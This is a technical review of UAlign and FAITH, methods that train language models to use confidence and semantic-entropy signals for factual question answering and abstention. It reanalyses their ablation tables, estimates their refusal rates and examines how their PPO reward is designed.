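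Xue and colleagues also tested a simpler method that required no training: they prompted the original models to recall relevant facts before answering. On NQ-Open, this gave slightly higher Precision than UAlign for both models. On LSQA with Mistral-7B, it gave a Precision of 79.2%, three points above UAlign, and nearly the same Truthfulness. But it did much worse than UAlign on TriviaQA, especially with Llama-3-8B (66.7% against 79.1% in Precision).

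### How often UAlign refuses

Xue and colleagues don't report refusals separately, but we can estimate them roughly from the two scores, Precision and Truthfulness. Truthfulness equals Precision times the share of questions that are known, plus the share that are unknown and refused. Ordinary SFT teaches a model to answer everything, so its share of unknown and refused questions should be close to zero. With Llama-3-8B on NQ-Open, SFT has a Precision of 41.4% and a Truthfulness of 16.6%, which implies that about 40% of the questions are known. The scores for prompting alone imply the same figure.

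UAlign's Precision on NQ-Open is 56.6%, and about 40% of the questions are known, so known questions that it answered correctly make up about 22.6% of all questions. Its Truthfulness is 26.1%, which leaves about 3.5% of all questions as unknown and refused. Since about 60% of the questions are unknown, UAlign refused only around one in 17 of them. The same calculation gives no correct refusals on SciQ. On TriviaQA it gives a negative number, which is impossible, so Xue and colleagues can't have used the same known and unknown labels for every method there. The estimate for NQ-Open may be unreliable for the same reason.

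Even so, most of UAlign's improvement seems to come from answering more of the known questions correctly. The evidence that it teaches a model to refuse is much weaker.

### Number of samples and cost

Two problems with using a single sample explain part of UAlign's early improvement as K rises from 1. First, the confidence is always 0 or 1 and the entropy is always 0, so the entropy predictor has nothing to learn. Second, many answerable questions get a refusal as their label. If the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, the question gets a refusal 80% of the time with one sample, but only 11% of the time with ten.

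Xue and colleagues didn't test more than ten samples, so they can't rule out further gains from taking more. In the first version of their paper, they said that taking more samples required too much computation and that sampling significantly limited the size of the dataset. In the revised version, they include timings and describe the amount of computation as relatively low.

The timings support the later view, at least for short answers. Sampling answers to 10,000 questions with Llama-3-8B took 25 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, so the full set of 94,000 would take about four hours. With Llama-3-70B, sampling ten answers to each of 10,000 questions took 2 hours 12 minutes, so the full set would take about 21 hours. Sampling one answer to each of the 10,000 took 1 hour 18 minutes. These figures don't include the time to train the four models.

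UAlign takes only slightly longer to answer a question than the original model. On one A100, the original Llama-3-8B answered the TriviaQA test questions in 58 minutes and UAlign took 66, an increase of 14%, or about 0.05 seconds per question. On NQ-Open, the time rose from 28 to 32 minutes. The predictors add little time because each writes only a number. They would account for an even smaller share of the total time if the answers were longer.

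### Predictors that stay fixed while the policy changes

Xue and colleagues train the two predictors on the original model's answers and don't update them during PPO, even though the policy changes. Suppose the original model answered a question correctly two times in ten, and PPO raises this to seven in ten. The confidence predictor will still output about 0.2. The prompt will therefore still indicate that the policy probably doesn't know the answer, and the reward model may score the policy's correct answers too low.

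*REIN* (2026), a later method for training models to abstain, treats the measured knowledge boundary as depending on the current policy, the number of samples and the decoding settings. On this view, a measurement made before training describes only the original model. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by remeasuring the boundary from the policy's own answers throughout training.

Xue and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the predictors alone. The reward model also stays fixed during PPO, and they see no need to update the predictors if the reward model that uses them doesn't change. They also argue that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, so its knowledge shouldn't change much. As evidence, they measured the confidence of Llama-3-8B on 9,960 TriviaQA questions before and after training:

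| Confidence | Questions before UAlign | Questions after UAlign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to below 0.25 | 2,404 | 2,116 | −288 |
| 0.25 to below 0.5 | 1,786 | 1,628 | −158 |
| 0.5 to below 0.75 | 1,509 | 1,747 | +238 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 4,261 | 4,469 | +208 |

Overall, the number of questions with a confidence of at least 0.5 rose by only 446, or 4.5% of the total. But the predictors have to be right about individual questions, and the table gives only totals. If 1,000 questions moved from the top row to the bottom and another 1,000 moved the other way, the table would look the same, yet the predictions for all 2,000 would be badly wrong. A better test would compare the old predictions with each question's new confidence, for example by recalculating the AUROC with the trained policy's answers.

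The table also can't show whether the policy has started to refuse. A refusal doesn't match the reference answer, so it counts as a wrong answer. If the policy used to always invent an answer to a question and now always refuses, its confidence is zero both times.

Still, out-of-date predictions may do less harm than it seems, because the policy learns how to respond to them while it trains. They don't have to be accurate as probabilities. If training made every question with a predicted confidence of 0.2 correct 30% of the time, the policy could learn to treat 0.2 as if it were 0.3. The serious problem would arise if training changed the order of the questions by difficulty, making some much easier for the model while others with the same prediction stayed just as hard. The benchmark results show that the fixed predictors are good enough to improve on plain PPO, but not how much better updated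 ones would be. Updating them once or twice would be practical at this scale, since sampling the whole training set again takes only about four hours, plus the time to retrain the predictors.

Changing the prompt could also make the measurements inaccurate, even if the model stayed the same. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the format around a question can affect the measured boundary as much as the calibration effects researchers are trying to study. Xue and colleagues vary the solved example when they measure confidence, which should average out some of this effect. But all ten prompts have the same layout, and none contains the confidence and entropy values that the policy later receives. The predictors therefore estimate how the original model would do with a slightly different prompt from the policy's.

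### Short answers only

All of UAlign's training and test questions have short answers, usually a name, a date or a term. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested UAlign on biographies, open-ended instructions or reasoning problems. Several parts of the method would need to change to handle these tasks.

Suppose the model has to write a biography containing 20 facts. Ten sampled biographies would probably include different facts, so no two would mean exactly the same thing. Each would form its own group, and the entropy would be at its maximum of 2.30 nats even if every statement were true. Confidence would also be hard to measure, because the matching rule works for "Golding" and "William Golding" but not for two biographies. Even with a better check, a single number couldn't show that the model was sure of the person's birthplace and unsure of the birth date.

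Refusal would also have to work differently. UAlign trains the model to refuse an unknown question entirely, but a good biography would leave out or qualify only the doubtful facts. UAlign could be adapted to split each text into separate claims and measure confidence and entropy for each one. This would take much more computation, because the model would have to write ten long texts for each prompt and another program would have to find and compare the claims in them.

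## What happens when confidence or entropy is removed from UAlign

Xue and colleagues ran two ablations on UAlign, experiments that remove one component of a system and measure what changes. First, they trained reward models that were given confidence, entropy, both or neither, and compared how well these models judged answers. Then they trained policies without confidence or without entropy. In both experiments, confidence mattered much more than entropy, and entropy was useful mainly when confidence was also present.

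### Accuracy of the reward model

The table gives the percentage of answers that each reward model correctly classified as right or wrong.

| Model and signals | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ-Open | LSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, neither | 82.31 | 79.00 | 67.45 | 70.12 |
| Llama-3-8B, confidence | 85.41 | 84.30 | 70.37 | 75.09 |
| Llama-3-8B, entropy | 82.05 | 77.90 | 67.85 | 70.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, both | 86.73 | 86.40 | 72.00 | 74.59 |
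| Mistral-7B, neither | 84.53 | 77.30 | 65.24 | 68.31 |
| Mistral-7B, confidence | 86.80 | 79.50 | 72.10 | 72.95 |
| Mistral-7B, entropy | 85.24 | 74.60 | 66.64 | 71.22 |
| Mistral-7B, both | 88.06 | 79.80 | 75.14 | 73.61 |

Confidence alone improved accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 2.2 to 6.9 points. Entropy alone lowered accuracy in three, raised it by less than 1.5 points in four, and raised it by 2.9 points in the other, Mistral-7B on LSQA.

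The effect of entropy depends on whether the reward model also receives confidence. With Llama-3-8B on SciQ, adding entropy alone lowers the score by 1.1 points, but adding it to confidence raises the score by 2.1 points. The next table shows this comparison for every dataset, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Entropy added to neither | Entropy added to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | −0.3 | +1.3 |
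| Llama-3-8B, SciQ | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Open | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, LSQA | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Mistral-7B, SciQ | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| Mistral-7B, NQ-Open | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Mistral-7B, LSQA | +2.9 | +0.7 |

In all six in-domain rows, entropy helps more when confidence is also present. On LSQA, the out-of-domain set, it helps less for both models when confidence is present, so what the reward models learned about combining the two numbers may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

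Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. SciQ has 1,000 test questions. If the test used one answer per question and two reward models disagreed on 10% of the answers, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about one point. The 1.1-point loss is therefore unconvincing, and the 2.1-point gain is borderline. TriviaQA has 9,960 questions, so the same rate of disagreement would typically produce a gap of only about 0.3 points, and the 1.3-point gains there are probably real.

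We can use the NQ-Open accuracies to compare the reward models with each other, but not to tell how good any of them is. Prompted Llama-3-8B answers only about a fifth of the NQ-Open questions correctly, so a reward model that rejected every answer would be right about 80% of the time, which is better than any of the eight NQ-Open results in the table. Xue and colleagues may have tested on a more even mix of right and wrong answers, but they don't describe the mix.

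The UAlign paper also doesn't specify whether the reward models received measured or predicted values in this test. Measured confidence would make the task much easier, because it is calculated using the reference answers. Based on the published distribution of Llama-3-8B's confidence on TriviaQA, a rule that ignored the answer and accepted it whenever measured confidence was above 0.5 would be right for between 72% and 90% of the sampled answers.

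### Why entropy needs confidence

Sets A and B from the earlier example help explain the interaction. Both set A (ten correct answers) and set B (the same wrong answer ten times) have zero entropy, so only confidence separates them. If models are consistently right more often than they are consistently wrong, a reward model given only entropy will learn to associate low entropy with correct answers and become more likely to accept the wrong answer in set B.

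It is less obvious what entropy adds to confidence. Sets C and D both contain four correct answers, so an answer drawn at random from either is correct 40% of the time, regardless of entropy. Entropy can only help in combination with the answer itself. The original model's most common answer is wrong in set C but correct in set D, so a reward model that could recognize that answer should reject it in C and accept it in D. The reward model might be able to recognize it, since it is an adapted copy of the original model, but Xue and colleagues didn't test this.

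High entropy can therefore mean two opposite things. Over all questions, it goes with wrong answers, but among questions with a confidence of 0.4, it means the wrong answers are scattered, so the most frequent answer is likely to be correct. A model given entropy without confidence can learn only the first pattern.

None of this explains why entropy alone would make a reward model worse, since the model could learn not to use an unhelpful number. The losses on SciQ may come from chance, or from the reward model relying too much on a pattern that held better on the other training questions.

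### Testing the 40% example

In Xue and colleagues' example, described earlier, high entropy is a reason to answer even though the correct answer has a confidence of only 40%. We can check this by listing the ways to group the six wrong answers when four of the ten are correct.

| Sizes of the wrong groups | Semantic entropy (nats) | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.67 | Wrong |
| 5, 1 | 0.94 | Wrong |
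| 4, 2 | 1.05 | Tie |
| 3, 3 | 1.09 | Correct |
| 4, 1, 1 | 1.19 | Tie |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | Correct |
| The five remaining groupings | 1.33 to 1.75 | Correct |

The argument holds for measured values of confidence and entropy. If confidence is 0.4 and entropy is above 1.2 nats, the correct answer must be the most common one, provided that all four correct answers fall into one group.

However, the argument applies mostly to questions with a confidence of 0.3 or 0.4. At 0.6 or more, the correct answer is the most common one whatever the entropy, and at 0.1 it can at best tie for most common. Before training, 1,786 of the 9,960 TriviaQA test questions (18%) had a confidence from 0.25 to 0.5.

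The policy also uses predicted values, which can be wrong. Suppose the model gives ten different wrong answers, so the true confidence is 0 and the entropy is 2.30 nats. If the confidence predictor mistakenly outputs 0.4, the high entropy will look like a reason to trust the model's most likely answer, even though all ten are wrong.

The comparison in the example also has a problem. Xue and colleagues, citing R-Tuning, say that earlier work which considered only confidence would refuse at 40% confidence. But the version of R-Tuning they trained as a baseline labels a question with a refusal only if all the sampled answers are wrong, so at 40% it keeps the reference answer. UAlign uses the same rule, so a version without entropy has no obvious reason to refuse such questions either.

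### Effects on the trained policy

If the example described a common situation, removing entropy should noticeably reduce Precision, the share of known questions that the policy answers correctly. The second ablation tests this. Together with plain PPO and the full system, it covers all four combinations of the two signals. These are the Precision scores in percent, with averages recalculated from the three in-domain datasets:

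| Precision | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ-Open | In-domain average | LSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, neither (plain PPO) | 76.32 | 75.70 | 54.07 | 68.70 | 72.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, entropy only | 74.13 | 74.05 | 54.19 | 67.46 | 74.25 |
| Llama-3-8B, confidence only | 78.43 | 75.39 | 56.68 | 70.17 | 76.14 |
| Llama-3-8B, both (UAlign) | 79.14 | 76.44 | 56.60 | 70.73 | 79.56 |
| Mistral-7B, neither (plain PPO) | 79.23 | 71.35 | 53.76 | 68.11 | 74.49 |
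| Mistral-7B, entropy only | 76.44 | 69.84 | 50.30 | 65.53 | 73.15 |
| Mistral-7B, confidence only | 80.18 | 72.90 | 52.21 | 68.43 | 75.34 |
| Mistral-7B, both (UAlign) | 82.10 | 73.21 | 54.17 | 69.83 | 76.29 |

The same versions have these Truthfulness scores:

| Truthfulness | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ-Open | In-domain average | LSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, neither (plain PPO) | 55.19 | 45.80 | 24.19 | 41.73 | 48.43 |
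| Llama-3-8B, entropy only | 54.45 | 45.00 | 23.60 | 41.02 | 52.06 |
| Llama-3-8B, confidence only | 57.69 | 47.50 | 27.56 | 44.25 | 54.43 |
| Llama-3-8B, both (UAlign) | 57.04 | 48.00 | 26.09 | 43.71 | 55.88 |
| Mistral-7B, neither (plain PPO) | 55.08 | 44.10 | 19.19 | 39.46 | 49.67 |
| Mistral-7B, entropy only | 55.13 | 43.50 | 17.88 | 38.84 | 47.06 |
| Mistral-7B, confidence only | 57.64 | 45.60 | 18.44 | 40.56 | 50.15 |
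| Mistral-7B, both (UAlign) | 59.05 | 46.70 | 19.64 | 41.80 | 52.89 |

Xue and colleagues don't specify whether they removed each signal from the prompt, the reward model or both. The most natural reading is that they removed it from both.

On the in-domain datasets, UAlign with entropy alone did worse than plain PPO, which uses neither entropy nor confidence. Average Precision was 1.2 points lower for Llama-3-8B and 2.6 points lower for Mistral-7B, and Truthfulness was also lower for both. On LSQA, the entropy-only version of Llama-3-8B beat plain PPO by 2.1 points in Precision and 3.6 in Truthfulness, but the Mistral-7B version scored 1.3 and 2.6 points lower than plain PPO.

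Removing entropy from the full system did much less damage. Average in-domain Precision fell by 0.6 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.4 for Mistral-7B. Truthfulness fell by 1.2 points for Mistral-7B but rose from 43.71% to 44.25% for Llama-3-8B. Most of that rise came from NQ-Open, where Truthfulness went up by 1.5 points and Precision hardly changed. The largest loss was 3.4 points of Precision for Llama-3-8B on LSQA, even though its reward model was slightly more accurate there without entropy.

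How much confidence helps depends on whether entropy is also used. For Mistral-7B, removing confidence from the full system lowers average Precision by 4.3 points, but adding it to plain PPO raises Precision by only 0.3. For Llama-3-8B, the figures are 3.3 and 1.5. The drops are so large partly because removing confidence leaves the policy with entropy alone, which is worse than using neither. Comparing only UAlign and its two ablations would therefore overstate how much confidence contributes by itself.

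A weaker reward model doesn't explain the poor results with entropy alone. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and LSQA, the reward model given only entropy was more accurate than the one given neither signal, yet the policy trained with entropy alone had lower Precision on all three datasets than the policy trained with neither. The prompt may be the cause, because an entropy of 0 doesn't indicate whether the answer the policy consistently gives is right or wrong. The two policies may also differ by chance.

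### UAlign without reinforcement learning

Dong and colleagues, who used UAlign as a baseline for FAITH, ran a third ablation. They left out PPO and only fine-tuned the model on prompts that contained the confidence and entropy values. For Llama-3-8B, average in-domain Precision fell from 70.7% to 70.2% and Truthfulness from 43.7% to 43.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning without these values reached only 61.5% Precision and 38.2% Truthfulness.

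On these figures, nearly all of UAlign's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from the numbers in the prompt, and reinforcement learning adds about half a point. The original ablations can't show this because they never separate the prompt from the reward model. But Dong and colleagues trained the version without PPO themselves, while the scores for full UAlign and ordinary fine-tuning come from the earlier paper. Their sample prompt shows a confidence of 0.833, or five out of six, so they seem to have calculated confidence from six answers per question instead of ten.

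The Mistral-7B results on NQ-Open show how much such differences can matter. Precision is 54.2% for full UAlign and 43.3% without PPO, while Truthfulness is 19.6% and 21.6%. If neither version refuses to answer, dividing Truthfulness by Precision gives the share of questions labeled as known, which is 36% for full UAlign and 50% without PPO. The two versions were probably scored with different labels, in which case the 11-point difference in Precision is weak evidence of PPO's effect.

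### Do the policies refuse unknown questions?

Xue and colleagues conclude that UAlign improves a model's ability to both refuse unknown questions and answer known ones. They don't publish refusal rates, but the earlier method for estimating UAlign's correct refusals (Truthfulness minus Precision times the share of known questions) also works for the other versions. For Llama-3-8B, the results from ordinary fine-tuning and from prompting with two solved examples imply nearly identical shares of known questions: 74% on TriviaQA, 63% on SciQ, 40% on NQ-Open and 68.5% on LSQA. The next table uses these shares to estimate correct refusals as a percentage of all questions.

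| Llama-3-8B version | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ-Open | LSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −1.5 | −1.8 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Entropy only | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Confidence only | −0.5 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| UAlign | −1.7 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 3.2 |
| Prompting to recall facts first | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| Refusing every unknown question | 26 | 37 | 60 | 32 |

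UAlign is far from the last row on every dataset. Even on LSQA, where its Truthfulness is highest relative to other methods, the estimate is 1.4 points out of a possible 32. The version without entropy seems to refuse somewhat more often on NQ-Open, which would account for its higher Truthfulness there. That would fit the 40% example, in which entropy makes the policy more likely to answer despite low confidence. But the difference is only about 50 questions out of 3,610.

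The negative numbers are again a sign that some of the scores use different labels. The second-to-last row shows roughly how large the error is. Its prompt asks the model to recall relevant facts and includes no example of a refusal, yet the calculation gives 3.9 points of correct refusals on TriviaQA. The estimate of 3.5 points for UAlign on NQ-Open is therefore weak evidence that UAlign refuses at all.

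Relabeling the questions for each trained model wouldn't solve the problem on TriviaQA. UAlign's two scores are possible together only if at least 27.9% of the questions, or about 2,780, are unknown. Xue and colleagues counted only 2,404 questions with a confidence below 0.25 before training and 2,116 after it, and unknown questions can be only a part of these. The scores and the counts must come from different samples or scoring rules.

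The R-Tuning row is even stranger. If the training questions are about as hard as the test questions, about 60% of R-Tuning's NQ-Open training labels were refusals, yet the calculation gives no correct refusals on that dataset. Either R-Tuning failed to teach the model to refuse, despite tens of thousands of refusal examples, or the scoring missed many refusals. If the scoring missed them, the UAlign model might also refuse more often than the table suggests.

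For Mistral-7B, the calculation is less useful because prompting and fine-tuning imply different shares of known questions on all three in-domain datasets. Only on LSQA do both give the same share, 64%. UAlign's correct refusals there make up 3.8% of all questions, or about one in nine of the unknown ones. This is the strongest evidence of refusal in the published scores, although the prompt that asks for recalled facts gets 1.6% by the same calculation.

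UAlign may refuse rarely because of how its policy is trained. In the published algorithm, supervised fine-tuning trains the two predictors and the reward model but not the policy. The policy learns through PPO, which can only reinforce answers the policy already produces. If the starting model almost never writes "Sorry, I don't know.", PPO has few refusals to reinforce, even if the reward model would score them highly.

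Amatya and colleagues counted refusals when they reproduced FAITH, which uses the same two scores as UAlign. Their model never refused on three datasets and refused 0.03% of questions on the fourth, although its predictor classified between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown. They conclude that Truthfulness was in effect just accuracy. A system of this kind can therefore earn a respectable Truthfulness score without refusing, though this doesn't prove that UAlign does. UAlign's published scores support the claim that it answers more known questions correctly, but they don't establish that it learns to refuse.

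### How much could be chance

Precision counts only known questions, so it uses only part of each test set. For Llama-3-8B, there are about 7,400 known questions in TriviaQA, 1,440 in NQ-Open, 700 in LSQA and 630 in SciQ. If two versions' results were independent, the standard error of the difference in their Precision would be about 0.7 points on TriviaQA, 1.8 on NQ-Open, 2.2 on LSQA and 2.4 on SciQ. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because every version answered the same questions.

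By this measure, removing confidence lowers Precision on TriviaQA by far more than chance would explain. The drop is 5.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.7 for Mistral-7B, or at least seven standard errors. Entropy alone is also worse than plain PPO on TriviaQA by more than chance would explain, with losses of 2.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.8 for Mistral-7B. The effect of removing entropy is less certain. Mistral-7B loses 1.9 points, nearly three standard errors, but Llama-3-8B loses only 0.7, about one. On SciQ, neither ablation changes Llama-3-8B's Precision by more than one standard error. Without entropy, Llama-3-8B's average Truthfulness rises by half a point, which is also less than its standard error of about 0.9 points.

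These calculations account only for chance in which questions were in the test. Training also involves randomness, and Xue and colleagues report one result per version, with no repeated runs. Two UAlign policies trained the same way would differ somewhat, but nobody has published how much.

Amatya and colleagues offer a rough comparison using a different method, FactGRPO, which rewards a model for claims that search results support. They trained a model twice on the same data, once with and once without a minor reward term that had little effect. The two resulting models got the same grade on only about 80% of the questions in two short-answer tests, but their overall accuracies were within a point of each other. If UAlign behaves similarly, retraining would change many individual answers but leave overall accuracy fairly stable. The large effects of confidence would then remain, but differences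 of half a point would still be too small to interpret.

### An unequal comparison

The ablations compare confidence and entropy on unequal terms. The confidence predictor learns from answers checked against the reference answers, while the entropy predictor learns only how much the answers differed from each other.

Both predictors take only the question as input, and the policy has the question too. A predicted confidence therefore contains no information beyond what is already in the question and the models' parameters. But it can give the policy access to what the predictor learned in training about which questions the original model gets right. Precision measures almost the same thing, so it isn't surprising that confidence helps more than entropy.

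A fairer test would compare entropy with a confidence measure that also needs no reference answers, such as the share of the ten answers that fall into the largest group. That share would be 1 for both set A and set B, so, like entropy, it could not distinguish them. If it helped the policy much less than accuracy-based confidence does, the advantage of confidence would come mainly from the reference answers. If it helped just as much, the reason might be that a share is easier for a model to use than an entropy.

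Xue and colleagues also didn't test the trained policy by giving it each question with another question's confidence and entropy. If Precision fell sharply, the policy would clearly be using the values. If it stayed the same, the benefit would have to come from elsewhere, such as a better reward model during training. Training a policy with random numbers in the prompt would help explain the entropy-only result by showing whether entropy is misleading or any uninformative number does the same harm. Amatya and colleagues tried something close to the first test with FAITH and found that accuracy rose slightly when they left FAITH's signal out of the prompt.

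## Describing the model's knowledge in words instead of numbers: FAITH

FAITH (Factuality Alignment through Integrating Trustworthiness and Honestness) uses the same two measurements as UAlign but passes them to the model as words. Dong and colleagues released it in April 2026, and a revised version followed at the ACL 2026 conference in July.

FAITH identifies three weaknesses in UAlign. It argues that a language model gets little from a raw number such as 0.833 and can make better use of words such as "known" and "honest". It also argues that a reward based only on correctness may encourage guessing, and it points out that UAlign can't look anything up. FAITH therefore describes the model's knowledge in words in the prompt, adds a term for that knowledge to the reward, and finally checks the answer against passages from Wikipedia.

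### Four verbal states

Dong and colleagues sample six answers and count the model as having knowledge if its confidence is above zero, and as honest if its entropy is zero. Combining the two gives four states. The last column shows where the earlier sets of ten answers would go.

| Confidence | Entropy | State | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0 | Has knowledge, honest | Set A |
| Above 0 | Above 0 | Has knowledge, not honest | Sets C and D |
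| 0 | 0 | No knowledge, honest | Set B |
| 0 | Above 0 | No knowledge, not honest | Several different wrong answers |

The scheme comes from *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024), which reported that probing identified what models knew with over 85% accuracy, but that the models often failed to express this knowledge in their answers.

Here "honest" has the unusual meaning that the model's answers agree with each other. In set B the model gives the same wrong answer every time and never admits ignorance, yet its state is "honest". A model that gave six different wrong answers, and so showed some doubt, would be "not honest". This weakens the case for words, because a model that draws on its existing understanding of "honest" would be misled about set B. Fine-tuning can teach it the special meaning, but could also teach it to attach that meaning to an arbitrary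 symbol.

The states also give sets C and D the same description, even though the most common answer is wrong in C and right in D. In UAlign, entropy distinguished the two sets.

The state "has knowledge, not honest" covers a wide range of accuracy. Suppose the model answers one question correctly 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and we sample six answers to each. The answers to the first question are all correct with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the answers to the second are all wrong with the same probability. For both questions, nearly all the remaining 47% of cases are a mixture of right and wrong answers, so the two questions are equally likely to get this state.

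Entropy contributes little to the other states. If all six answers mean the same thing and at least one is correct, all six should be correct, so zero entropy on a known question means a confidence of 1. Confidence alone separates questions into three groups (1, 0, or in between). Entropy only divides the unknown questions further, into those where the model repeats one wrong answer and those where it gives several.

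There are exceptions, because the two measurements compare answers differently. In the sample UAlign prompt that Dong and colleagues show, the confidence is 0.833 because five of the six answers matched the reference, but the entropy is zero because all six fell into one group.

For the rule to work, the model's probabilities in the published entropy formula must also be rescaled to add up to one. Otherwise, if every sample gives the same answer with a probability of 0.6, the entropy is −0.6 × ln 0.6, or 0.31, instead of zero. Dong and colleagues presumably did rescale them, because they say zero entropy indicates that all the answers have the same meaning.

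### Why six samples?

Dong and colleagues write that UAlign also uses six samples, but Xue and colleagues use ten. The separate argument given earlier for six samples assumes that a model with the relevant knowledge answers correctly at least half the time, so the probability of six wrong answers in a row is at most 0.5⁶, or about 0.016.

The calculation is right, but the assumption excludes the cases that FAITH is meant to help. Dong and colleagues want to close the "know–tell gap", in which a model has knowledge but fails to express it. If a model gives the right answer more than half the time, that is already its most common answer, and taking the most common of several samples would usually find it. FAITH is mostly needed for facts that the model gets right less than half the time, and six samples at a low temperature often miss the right answer to those.

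The scores for larger K support the earlier suspicion that the test labels changed along with K. If Llama-3-8B never refuses, the share of known questions equals Truthfulness divided by Precision. On SciQ, this share rises from 61.9% with six samples to 67.1% with eight, 68.2% with ten and 68.6% with twelve. Truthfulness on SciQ rose from 49.7% to 55.4%, but it would have reached only about 50% if the share of known questions had stayed at 61.9%.

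### Training and the reward

FAITH trains one predictor to read a question and name its state, while UAlign needs two, one for each of its numbers. In the next stage, SFT, the prompt contains the question and its state, and the desired response is always the reference answer, so the model learns to give an answer even when the state is "no knowledge". UAlign instead replaces the reference answers to unknown questions with refusals.

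A reward model then learns to score answers for PPO. The intended reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus a term from −2 to +2 that depends on the state:

| State | Added term | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has knowledge, honest | +2 | 3 | 2 |
| Has knowledge, not honest | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| No knowledge, honest | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| No knowledge, not honest | −2 | −1 | −2 |

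The state is fixed before PPO begins, so the added term is the same for every answer to a given question. A wrong answer can earn 2 points while a correct one loses a point, but only when they answer different questions. PPO learns by comparing possible answers to the same question.

Call the added term b(x), where x is the question, and the ordinary reward r(x, y), where y is the answer. The policy's average reward on that question is

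Σ π(y|x) × [r(x, y) + b(x)] = Σ π(y|x) × r(x, y) + b(x),

because the probabilities π(y|x) add up to one. The average rises by b(x) whatever the policy does, so the best policy is the same with or without the added term. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback, uses the same fact in deriving the best policy under a KL penalty.

PPO's value function removes the term in practice. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, an accurate value function predicts 0.4, so a correct answer has an advantage of +0.6 and a wrong one has −0.4. With the state "no knowledge, not honest", the rewards are −1 and −2 and the prediction is −1.6, so the advantages are the same. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) gives the general rule that subtracting a quantity that depends only on the prompt doesn't bias the direction in which training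 pushes the policy.

Under the published rule, a refusal gets the same reward as a wrong answer because neither matches the reference answer. The added term therefore can't discourage guessing, which was one reason for introducing it.

In a real training run, the cancellation is only approximate. Until the value function has learned the added terms, even a wrong answer to a question in the first state will look better than expected, which makes the updates noisier. PPO's limited steps can also leave small effects. But the state is in the prompt, so the value function should learn the four terms quickly. None of these side effects would systematically teach the policy to be honest.

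The term would matter if Dong and colleagues kept remeasuring the states from the policy's own answers. The policy could then raise its reward by changing its state, though the change wouldn't always be useful. For example, on a question it couldn't answer, it would gain a point by repeating one wrong answer instead of giving several different ones.

Another weakness, which UAlign shares, is that the reward model can often predict the reward from the knowledge state without using the answer. All six sampled answers are wrong when the state is "no knowledge", and nearly all are correct when it is "has knowledge, honest". Only questions in the remaining state, "has knowledge, not honest", regularly train the reward model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The policy can improve most on those questions, but if PPO led it to answer a "no knowledge" question correctly, the reward model's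 training data would contain no such example.

The two versions of the paper differ on whether the reward model also receives the reference answer. The July version includes the reference in the training formula but not in the PPO formula. If the reward model had the reference, it could simply compare the answer it is scoring with it.

### Words against numbers

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by training both systems with SFT only, using numbers in UAlign's prompts and states in FAITH's. The table includes these versions and the later stages of each system. In-domain scores are averages over TriviaQA, SciQ and NQ-Open, recalculated from the scores for each dataset because some published averages don't match them.

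| Model and version | In-domain Precision | In-domain Truthfulness | WebQuestions Precision | WebQuestions Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UAlign, SFT only | 70.22 | 43.27 | 66.12 | 32.58 |
| Llama-3-8B, UAlign | 70.73 | 43.71 | 66.88 | 33.01 |
| Llama-3-8B, FAITH, SFT only | 72.27 | 44.54 | 66.94 | 33.10 |
| Llama-3-8B, FAITH, SFT and PPO | 73.74 | 45.34 | 67.31 | 33.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, FAITH with retrieval | 74.31 | 46.09 | 67.99 | 34.03 |
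| Mistral-7B, UAlign, SFT only | 65.61 | 41.30 | 55.34 | 36.87 |
| Mistral-7B, UAlign | 69.83 | 41.80 | 56.47 | 37.02 |
| Mistral-7B, FAITH, SFT only | 71.85 | 44.83 | 51.99 | 41.77 |
| Mistral-7B, FAITH, SFT and PPO | 72.43 | 45.19 | 55.48 | 38.65 |
| Mistral-7B, FAITH with retrieval | 72.22 | 45.34 | 58.04 | 40.43 |

With SFT only, describing the model's knowledge in words instead of numbers raises Llama-3-8B's average in-domain Precision by 2.1 points and its Truthfulness by 1.3. The Precision gain on TriviaQA is 2.5 points, which is more than the choice of test questions would explain. The gains of 3.0 points on SciQ and 0.7 on NQ-Open could be due to chance. For Mistral-7B, Precision rises by 6.2 points and Truthfulness by 3.5, and the Precision gain on SciQ is more than 10 points.

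Some of the SciQ scores are hard to explain. The test set has 1,000 questions, so the Truthfulness score from a single run must be a multiple of 0.1%. But the published scores are 48.65% and 47.65% for the two SFT versions of Llama-3-8B, and 49.99% for full FAITH. Unless these are averages over several runs, they must contain errors.

Even if the scores are right, the comparison changes two things at once. It replaces numbers with words, and it reduces the many possible combinations of confidence and entropy to four states. The model therefore sees many more training examples of each state than of each pair of numbers, and the predictor has an easier task. A fairer test would use four arbitrary symbols for the states, or numbers rounded to four pairs of values. If either did as well as the words, the reduction to four states would explain the gain. Dong and colleagues report no such test.

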